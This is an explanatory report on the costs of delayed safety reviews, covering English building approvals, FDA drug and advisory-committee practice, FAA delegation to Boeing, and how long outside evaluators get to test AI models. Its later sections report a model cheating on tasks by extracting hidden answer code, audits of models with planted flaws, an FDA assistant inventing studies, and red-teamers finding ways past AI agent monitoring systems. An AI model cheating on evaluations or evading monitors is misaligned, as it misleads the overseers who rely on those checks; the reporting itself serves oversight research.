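A developer that pays for all of the delay but bears only a fifth of the harm would choose no review. Each week of review initially reduces the total expected harm by $25 million, but the developer's share of that reduction is only $5 million, while the week costs it $10 million. At these figures, a developer would want some review only if it bore more than 40% of the harm.

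An authority can review a product for too long if people blame it for accidents but hardly notice its delays. If officials act as though a week's delay cost only $2 million, they will choose a review of about ten weeks. The total cost is then about $109 million, more than the cost of releasing the product unreviewed.

The best review is worth about $23 million after subtracting the cost of its own delay. Each week in the queue costs another $10 million, so a wait of more than about 2.3 weeks costs more than the review is worth. For the single reviewer described earlier, who was busy 80% of the time with three-week reviews, the average wait was 12 weeks. The authority need not abandon the review, because shortening the queue by one week would save $10 million per case, enough to pay for many reviewers.

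The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the harm were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the best review would last nearly 13 weeks and would justify a wait of more than a year and a half. In the model, the first week of review removes the most risk, but a real review may find little until its later stages, which would make a short review worth less than the table indicates.

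The model leaves out the time needed to fix a flaw, false alarms, the care a developer takes because it expects a review, and the chance of recalling a product before it does its full damage. The weekly cost may also change as the wait goes on, for example if a competitor releases first or a lender withdraws. The model gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a developer and a dollar lost by someone who can't go home.

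### What happens when time runs out

When no reviewer is available, what happens when the deadline expires determines who bears the loss. Using the same invented figures, suppose a case faces a six-week queue. If the applicant has to wait through the queue and then the best review, delay costs $97 million and the remaining expected harm is $40 million. If approval is automatic after four weeks, delay costs only $40 million, but the review hasn't started and the expected harm is still $100 million.

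The totals are almost the same, at $137 million and $140 million, but automatic approval moves about $60 million of the expected cost from the applicant and its customers to the people the flaw would hurt. The FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials is a form of automatic approval, whereas high-rise developers in England have to wait for a decision.

Automatic refusal also puts the burden of delay on the applicant, who has to apply again and may have to go to the back of the queue. It protects people from a flawed new product but leaves them with any danger that the product or repair would have removed.

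If an application is approved automatically when the review deadline passes, the applicant can gain by answering questions slowly or filing when reviewers are busy, unless the authority can pause the deadline. If the applicant must instead wait for a decision, however long it takes, the applicant has every reason to answer quickly, but the authority loses little by deciding late.

### Residents of unsafe buildings

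In October 2023, residents of Skyline Chambers in Manchester had to leave their homes after an assessment found serious fire safety defects. Two years later they were still in temporary accommodation. *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval* (Apps, 2025) describes one resident who was still paying a mortgage and a management fee on a flat he couldn't legally enter.

A shortage of reviewers caused part of that wait. The building inspector on the case had too much work and didn't turn up to meetings, and the regulator took months to find a replacement. The owner, Wallace Estates, applied in November 2024 and got approval in September 2025, about eight months after the eight-week legal limit. It put the cost of the delay at £100,000 a month in alternative accommodation and lost rent, so those eight months cost it about £800,000. But the residents had already been out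 for 13 months when Wallace applied, so the regulator was responsible for less than half of their two years away.

Other residents stayed in their homes while they waited. Cladding panels had already fallen off one building, and this could happen again. Its owner had put up protective decks, but these might not work in high winds. The application for repairs had been with the regulator for 11 months. At a London block, 60 new fire doors sat outside in shipping containers because the regulator had rejected the first application and hadn't finished reviewing the revised one. A fire risk assessment had made replacing the doors a high priority.

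In cases like these, delay puts people at risk as well as costing money. If counting the hazard doubled the model's weekly cost of delay to $20 million, the best review would take less than a week. A review would still matter, since the new cladding might be as dangerous as the old. But the authority would have a strong reason to put such cases first, though in 2025 England's regulator gave priority to new homes.

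While they wait for approval, residents may also have to pay for temporary protection such as a *waking watch*, a patrol that looks for fires and raises the alarm, usually day and night. FPA's *Developers remediating buildings are not liable to pay for interim safety measures* reports that the housebuilder Vistry said its repair agreement with the government didn't cover such costs, which left leaseholders (people who own their flats on long leases) to pay. A developer that has to make repairs but doesn't have to pay for patrols loses less from a late approval than the residents do.

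The regulator isn't responsible for everything these residents have lost. At one north London estate, flats fell in value by £100,000 and insurance premiums rose sixfold during a five-year delay, according to Inside Housing's *Five-year delay to cladding remediation wipes £100,000 off value of leasehold flats*. The developer had originally proposed to leave the unsafe cladding in place. Government programmes were monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible repairs, according to Loc (2026) in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*. That total includes blocks waiting for money or builders as well as those waiting for approval.

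### Empty flats and developers' costs

Matt Voyce of the developer Quintain told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in June 2025 that his company had finished 185 flats at Wembley the previous November and December. It still couldn't let anyone move in, but hoped to in July. The project had passed to the regulator partway through construction, when the private firm inspecting it went bust.

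It is much less clear how many other finished flats stood empty. The law firm Irwin Mitchell found through a freedom of information request that 44 applications at gateway 3, the check before people move in, had waited more than three months without a decision. These covered 5,594 homes, and the firm assumed they were all empty. According to The Construction Index's *Gateway 3 delays keep more than 5,000 homes empty*, the regulator called this a mistake because most gateway 3 cases involved work on occupied buildings.

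The regulator is probably right about the total, since no new building had yet gone through both gateway 2 and gateway 3. But it had inherited some projects, such as Quintain's, so some homes were certainly empty. It had found significant safety problems in several of those projects, where the wait may have protected the people due to move in.

Late approval also hurts builders. Clients often hold back part of the payment until gateway 3, and the amount held back can be a subcontractor's entire profit, as Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* (2026) explains. A firm that can't collect this money may struggle to pay for materials on its next job, or go bankrupt, even if its own work was fine.

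For developers waiting at gateway 2, interest is the easiest cost to measure. Mark Reynolds, co-chair of the Construction Leadership Council, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that a year's wait adds about £1 million to £1.5 million in interest on a scheme of 500 to 800 homes. That is about £1,250 to £3,000 a home, or £19,000 to £29,000 a week for the whole scheme.

Rising construction costs can matter more. Reynolds put construction inflation at 4%, down from 12% in 2022. At 4%, a year's delay would add £6 million to a hypothetical scheme that costs £150 million to build. Apps found that contractors would rarely hold a price for more than three months, so a developer that waits longer has to renegotiate and may lose its contractor to other work.

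Some developers respond to delay by building less. Reynolds was considering a smaller building for a site in Stevenage, with about 100 fewer homes. According to G15's *Industry and Regulators Lords Select Committee Inquiry into the Building Safety Regulator* (2025), some of London's large housing associations had redesigned schemes to fall just below 18 metres, where the stricter checks begin. Delay was only one reason, since taller blocks also need a second staircase. The people who would have lived in the unbuilt flats lose out, but they can't complain because they don't know they were affected.

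Developers have an interest in making the delays sound as harmful as possible. Giles Grover of the campaign group End Our Cladding Scandal told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that developers were "weaponising" the delays while the government pursued a target of 1.5 million new homes. His members also wanted faster repairs, but not less checking. FPA's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings* describes a survey of fire safety professionals in which many complained of poor resources and guidance, but just over half thought the new process was making buildings safer.

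### The long argument over slow drug approval

Since the 1970s, economists have tried to measure the cost of delay in drug approval. The FDA's most famous delay came in the early 1960s, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better safety evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and the delay prevented a similar disaster in the United States. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

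The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 US drug amendments did more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since they passed. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing or late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs. Around the same time, the physician William Wardell showed that many new medicines reached British patients before American ones, a delay that critics of the FDA called the "drug lag".

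Later work weakened the case against the law without disproving it. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that drug innovation had also declined in Britain, though less steeply, so American regulation could explain only part of the American decline. Getting a drug first wasn't always an advantage. British patients could take practolol, a heart drug that Americans never got, but it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

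The FDA's 1992 fee programme allowed a more direct test because it shortened reviews. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life lost.

That limit covers only withdrawn drugs. Adding harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new safety warnings would narrow the gap, but that harm would have to be very large to close it. The result supports hiring more reviewers more clearly than cutting reviews short, since the programme did both and the estimate can't separate their effects.

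The original lag has also reversed. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that the FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review of a new drug between 2001 and 2010, compared with 366 at the EMA. About 64% of the drugs that both agencies approved were approved first in the United States. Peltzman's figures are therefore a poor guide to how long American patients wait now. His argument that regulators notice the victims of bad drugs more than the victims of late ones still applies, because a patient who dies before an approval rarely appears in any record of the decision.

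### Ways to move the cost

User fees make the applicant pay for the review. In England, Voyce cited a consultant's estimate that the regulator's charges for a new building averaged £27,000 up to gateway 2 and could reach £83,000. On Reynolds's figures, £27,000 is about one week's interest on a large scheme. The developer of such a scheme could therefore pay double the average charge and still save money if the extra fee cut the wait by two weeks. Voyce said he would probably pay more in return for transparency and a definite date.

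Higher fees may not speed up approvals while qualified inspectors are scarce. G15's members were divided about paying more, partly because the money would come out of their budgets for affordable homes.

When England's regulator charges for checking how an occupied block is managed, the owner can also pass the fee on to leaseholders who never agreed to it. In drug regulation, the common objection to fees is that the FDA depends on money from the companies it regulates and negotiates its goal dates with them.

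A *priority review voucher* rewards a company for developing a drug the public wants by offering faster review of a different drug. Since 2007 the FDA has awarded vouchers to companies that win approval for certain drugs against neglected tropical diseases, and Congress later added other categories, including rare childhood diseases. A company can use its voucher or sell it. In 2015 AbbVie paid $350 million for one.

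The voucher can speed up the review of a drug that has no medical reason for priority, and other applicants may wait longer as a result, even though the company pays the FDA an extra fee. The benefit to the public is also uncertain. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found few studies of the vouchers, and those studies found little or no effect on drug development.

In June 2025 the FDA announced another kind of voucher, for companies whose products serve national priorities. The agency aims to decide on these products within one to two months. The vouchers can't be sold, so companies can't buy a place in the queue, but officials choose who goes first, which increases the risk of political favouritism.

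Compensation for late decisions shifts some of the cost of delay to the authority or the public. English councils, for example, generally have to refund the fee for a major planning application if they haven't decided it within 26 weeks, unless the applicant agrees to more time. The refund is usually tiny compared with the cost of the delay, and it takes money from a council that may be late because it can't afford enough staff. The council can also avoid the refund by refusing the application in time, so an applicant who fears a refusal will usually agree to an extension, and then gets no refund.

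Drug companies can get much more valuable compensation through their patents. A 1984 US law lets a company recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and FDA review, but the extended patent can't run for more than 14 years after approval. This gives companies a reason to develop drugs that take a long time to test. The extension also delays cheaper copies, so patients who have already waited for the drug, or their insurers, pay the higher price for longer.

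## Can the pool of reviewers be enlarged without weakening the review?

An authority short of outside experts can relax its independence rules, let the applicant's own engineers do some of the checking, give part of the work to software, or train and pay more specialists. Relaxing the rules looks easiest because the experts it would admit already exist. The FDA has worked under both tighter and looser rules for its advisory committees, and its records give a rough idea of how many experts it could gain.

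### Looser conflict rules

US law keeps FDA committee members out of matters that affect their own finances or those of close family. Before each meeting, members fill in a form listing their investments, consulting work, research grants and other ties to the topic. FDA staff rely on these answers and don't check them against other sources, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Staff also look for ties that might make a member seem partial, such as a close relationship with someone at the company.

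The FDA can waive an advisory committee member's financial conflict if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's advice. In January 2025, one member got a waiver to discuss an injection for leg pain despite owning $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary, and the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The agency must publish financial waivers at least 15 days before the meeting. If a member only seems partial, the agency can give a separate permission, which it doesn't publish.

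In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant to advisory committee members. The cap fell each year, reaching 75% of a base rate by fiscal 2012, according to the text of the law published by GPO. The committees' vacancy rate reached 24% that year, Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reported. Congress then removed the cap, and by the end of fiscal 2013 the vacancy rate had fallen to 14%, an all-time low according to Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*.

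That timing suggests the cap had made recruitment harder, but the vacancy rate has since doubled with no cap in place. It rose from 14% in fiscal 2022 to 21% in 2023 (FDA, *Fiscal Year 2023’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*) and 28% in 2024 (FDA, *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*).

A lack of willing experts doesn't explain most of that rise. In fiscal 2024, 81 seats came open on the drug centre's committees and the FDA filled 42, which left 80 of 219 seats empty. The centre received 168 nominations that year of people who appeared qualified and had agreed to serve after hearing about the conflict rules. The cancer committee had eight such nominees and seven new vacancies, but the FDA filled only one seat.

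Some of these nominees may have applied late in the year or had the wrong specialty. Nominees were also unevenly spread, and the committee on obstetric, reproductive and urological drugs had only one for its seven empty seats. But across the drug centre, slow appointments seem to have left more seats empty than conflicts of interest did.

The records of individual meetings also suggest that looser conflict-of-interest rules would add few people. The FDA contacted 762 people about serving at 32 meetings in fiscal 2024, and 449 attended. Possible conflicts of interest kept 49 away, and 264 didn't serve for other reasons. Waiving every conflict would therefore have raised attendance by at most 11%. That figure may understate the rules' effect, because experts who expect to fail the check may never apply or may give another reason for declining.

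Conflicts of interest affect a larger share of invitations in some fields than in others. GAO counted 15 recusals and one waiver among 496 invitations to meetings of the committees that review opioids, from June 2018 to May 2025. The drug centre's other committees had 123 recusals and 51 waivers among 2,566 invitations up to the end of fiscal 2024. Nearly half of those recusals and waivers came from the cancer committee, where 57 of 673 invitations ended in a recusal.

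Whether looser rules weaken the advice depends on whether members with conflicts vote differently. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds. If half of the members without ties supported a drug, about 60% of the first group and 83% of the second would support it.

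Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant difference. This may be because their competing interests offset each other, or because they were the most sought-after experts in the field. Either way, a scientist who has consulted for most companies in an industry looks like a safer choice for a waiver than one who advises only the applicant.

Other studies found weaker effects. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues found that each additional member with a conflict was associated with a 10% greater likelihood of the meeting favouring the drug, according to RAPS. But excluding those members would not have changed the overall vote, Pink Sheet reported. A review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affected members'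 votes. The clearest effect was among members of the public who spoke at meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also weaken review. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on committees fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. Less expert members may be slower to spot a weak trial. An authority that replaces a conflicted specialist with an independent generalist therefore can't assume that its review has become stricter.

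A July 2026 meeting illustrates the risk of accepting too many reviewers with ties to industry. The FDA asked its committee on compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves, whether to allow seven peptides that wellness clinics promote for healing and anti-ageing. Earlier panels had consisted mostly of academics. At least seven members of the new one had ties to peptide businesses or clinics, according to HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026). A health department spokesperson said all the members had passed the usual ethics review.

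Howard (2026) reported in *The future of peptides in the US is about to become clearer* that FDA staff advised against all seven peptides for lack of evidence, but the committee backed six of them. All six would have been defeated if two members had changed sides. Lurie, a former FDA official, said a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the outcome. The health secretary had publicly supported wider access to peptides, so a shortage of experts probably wasn't the reason for these appointments. Still, the case shows that a panel can satisfy the formal rules and give little independent advice.

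GAO found that outsiders have difficulty judging how the FDA applies its rules on financial conflicts of interest. The FDA withdrew its ten-step guidance on those conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it as of March 2026. Without published criteria, an applicant or a patient group can't easily tell whether a waiver reflects a shortage of expertise or a preference for a particular person.

### The applicant's own engineers

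The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, greatly expands its capacity by letting manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all this work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In 2005 the FAA introduced a system under which it authorises a company to run a unit of engineers and inspectors who decide whether parts of a design meet the regulations. The company employs them, so they are not external reviewers. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate, keeps the rest and supervises the unit. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

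The MAX had new flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Late in development, in 2016, Boeing had extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the earlier design. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the certification documents didn't fully reflect such changes and that FAA staff knew too little about the system to judge it properly. The FAA had delegated much of the checking without knowing how important this part of the design had become.

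In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX, several engineers in Boeing's unit with FAA authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding engineers in this role perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

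A regulator that depends on the applicant for information can make a bad decision even when its own staff decide. The FAA itself determined how much training MAX pilots needed, and in a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials responsible. Delegation also gave Boeing influence over the people who were supposed to question the company's information.

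A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals whom a company chooses for its unit, and to appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with them. Managers who interfere with the engineers' work can face penalties. The law also stops the FAA from delegating decisions on critical new features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

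These changes protect the engineers better, but Boeing still pays them. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. The reforms also use up some of the FAA staff time that delegation saves, because staff have to vet more people and examine more of the design.

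The FAA has adjusted how much it delegates to Boeing as its confidence in the company has changed. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing's unit issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks. This works for repeated inspections of a known design, since FAA inspectors can compare their own findings with Boeing's. Such a comparison is much harder to make for a one-off judgement about new software.

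### Software that does part of the work

Software doesn't have the conflict of interest that an applicant's employee would have as a reviewer, but someone still has to check its work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise documents, compare drug labels and write code. To promote an earlier pilot, the agency had quoted an official who said that review tasks that used to take three days could now be finished in minutes. This was one person's account of some tasks, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole drug review became.

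CNN reported the following month that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones, according to current and former FDA employees. Some found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but one said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Elsa also lacked access to many documents that companies submit. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and staff could choose whether to use it.

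Such a tool adds less capacity the longer reviewers spend checking its output. In the one-reviewer model, suppose the reviewer is busy 90% of the time before software cuts each review from three weeks to two. The average wait falls from 27 weeks to three. If checking the output uses half of the time saved, the average wait is 7.5 weeks. That is still a large improvement, but a reviewer under pressure has an obvious reason to skip the checks.

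Evaluators of AI models can automate more of their work because they can run thousands of conversations with a model and use another model to score the answers. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this approach on models with deliberately planted flaws. A software agent investigating one of these models identified the underlying flaw in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held a wide range of short conversations, exposed the planted behaviour in seven of ten models.

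These results support using software for broad searches that a small team couldn't do by hand, but not treating a clean result as proof of safety. Newer models probably do better, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The researchers also knew the right answer, which an evaluator examining an unreleased model doesn't.

Automated scoring can also go wrong. In August 2025 METR, the evaluation non-profit, compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 programming tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the passing work that METR's staff examined was good enough to use unchanged. The tests had missed problems such as poor documentation and gaps in test coverage, so they overstated the model's ability. A scorer that made the same kind of mistake when judging safeguards would overstate the model's safety.

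Automation can also make an evaluator dependent on the applicant in a new way. If the evaluator uses a company's current model to examine its next one, the applicant supplies both the product and the tool for testing it, and the two models may share blind spots. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using models from several companies and by having people reread a random sample of the results as well as those the software flagged.

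### More specialists

Training new reviewers keeps them independent but takes years. In the United States, a fire protection engineer usually needs about eight years to get a professional licence, including a four-year degree and about four years of relevant work, and must pass two exams. A nuclear inspector at the NRC typically needs up to two years to qualify, but usually arrives with a technical degree. People who already know the subject can therefore be trained fastest, because they need to learn only how to review it.

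Training also takes time from already scarce reviewers. Suppose the single reviewer who is 90% busy spends one day in 20 teaching a trainee. That leaves 5% less time for reviews, so the reviewer becomes about 95% busy and the average wait would eventually rise from 27 weeks to 57. The queue wouldn't grow that far in two years, but it would keep getting longer throughout the training. Once the trainee qualifies and the two share a queue, the average wait for the same number of cases settles below one week. An authority that waits for a crisis before it starts training will therefore make the crisis worse at first.

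Higher pay can bring in qualified people sooner, but private employers can respond by offering more, as the London Fire Brigade found with its engineers. AI evaluators such as METR also compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. Higher pay may work better for part-time advisers, who don't have to give up their main job. The FDA's advisers can work up to 130 days a year as special government employees, and they are paid and have their travel costs covered. The FDA doesn't publish enough detail to show how many of the 264 people who declined for "other reasons" in 2024 would have come for more money or with earlier notice.

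Recently retired engineers could serve as reviewers while new specialists train. They have the knowledge, more free time, and no current employer to please. But a pension that holds the applicant's shares can still create a conflict of interest, and in a fast-changing field their knowledge may soon be out of date.

### Capacity now or independence later?

Waivers can add a reviewer within weeks, and delegation can add hundreds once a company has a unit in place, but both bring in people with a stake in the result. Waivers are safer than delegation when the reviewer's interest is small, the reasons are public and most of the panel has no conflict. Delegation suits routine checks that the authority can repeat on a sample, and is most dangerous for new features that the authority's own staff don't yet understand. Software can save time on searching and summarising almost immediately, as long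 as an independent person has time to check the results.

Of the four options, only training adds independent expert judgement, and it is the slowest. An authority can save some time without losing independence by appointing willing candidates faster, or by using its current specialists better, as England's building regulator did with batching and a central team. The FDA would probably gain more advisers by filling its empty seats than by waiving every conflict of interest.

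## How much time do outside evaluators of AI models get?

Outside evaluators usually get between a few working days and three weeks to test a major AI model before its release. The developer controls how long they have, because it decides when to give them access and when to release the model.

A few organisations appear often in the published records. Besides SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute, they include METR and Apollo Research. METR tests how much a model can do on its own, especially in software and AI research, and Apollo looks for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit lab, studies how models behave in different circumstances. The AI Security Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release.

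### From first access to published result

OpenAI gave METR a first *checkpoint* (a saved version) of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR evaluated it over three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, the date METR gives for its report.

The dates of access come from a list in the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The list quotes evaluators' reports and *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors.

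The window for outside evaluation of GPT-5 ran from 10 July to 1 August, or 17 weekdays. It is the longest documented window among recent models on the list, but slightly shorter than the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard.

In its best-known test, METR gives a model software tasks and compares its results with the time a human programmer would need. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts. GPT-5 could finish tasks that took people about three hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

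A later evaluation shows that interpreting the results can take up much of the time evaluators have. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a technical guide and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

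The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones.

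OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to approve METR's post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How long the windows have been

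The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from SecureBio's own report, and the rest come from the system cards and reports that miclchen quotes.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
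| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
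| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

Some of these figures count weekends and others don't. SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April, which included only six weekdays. OpenAI's and METR's figures for o3 and o4-mini may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

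METR had six days to evaluate o1-preview in 2024, three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, and then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two other evaluators also got less time in 2026. The AI Security Institute had eight days for Opus 4.5 but three working days for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. SecureBio had six weekdays for GPT-5.5 and four for GPT-6 Astra.

Two such comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit testers' accounts in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

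The evaluations in the table probably aren't typical of the industry, because the table includes only those with a published duration. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, but its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol work doesn't give the dates of access. Evaluators may also have less time for testing than the access window suggests, because they have to set up their tools and may receive a new version of the model halfway through.

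### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. Its existing tests wouldn't have been enough. If Apollo had published a weak result anyway, readers might have mistaken it for a reassuring one.

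*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a review of published evaluations, standards and earlier research, concludes that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use public benchmarks and familiar prompts, but they usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed.

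Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. So when the time for review ran out, the default was release, as under an automatic approval rule, except that Anthropic set the deadline itself.

Some outside scrutiny of Opus 4.6 was published after the model's release on 5 February. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its own report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. By then the findings could affect how Anthropic used the model or wrote its next report, but not whether it released the model.

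### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that improvement came from AI. It worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November. The work spanned 57 weekdays, compared with the three working days the AI Security Institute had for Opus 4.6.

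Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR also reported, in an account quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. METR believed these two researchers were the company's leading experts on the subject.

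METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and thought most of it probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research.

The extra time affected at least one part of the analysis. METR looked for limits on data, computing power or new ideas that might slow progress over the next year. It found no significant ones, but its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the study had ended after a week, METR would have had to publish one of its earlier views or leave the question out.

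METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, which an evaluator with access only to the model could not have done. METR found that the public report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, Scripps News reported.

The public couldn't check METR's work, even with the long window. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers.

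The study is not a direct model for pre-release testing, because no release depended on it. METR has had similar freedom in other work that didn't delay a product. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Later in 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and also found new weaknesses. Evidently, one or two people can do useful work if they have time and access.

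### Are there too few evaluators?

METR had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire researchers and that the problem was a shortage of talent, not money, according to Business Standard. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay the top advertised salary for a year to 141 people, four times its staff, if none of it went to computing or other costs. METR may spread the money over several years, but the figures support Barnes's claim that it could afford to hire more people if it found them.

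She still has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage, since doing so may encourage people to apply. A high salary also doesn't prove that nobody else could do the work. METR may be looking for rare skills, or candidates may prefer AI companies that offer shares as well as a salary.

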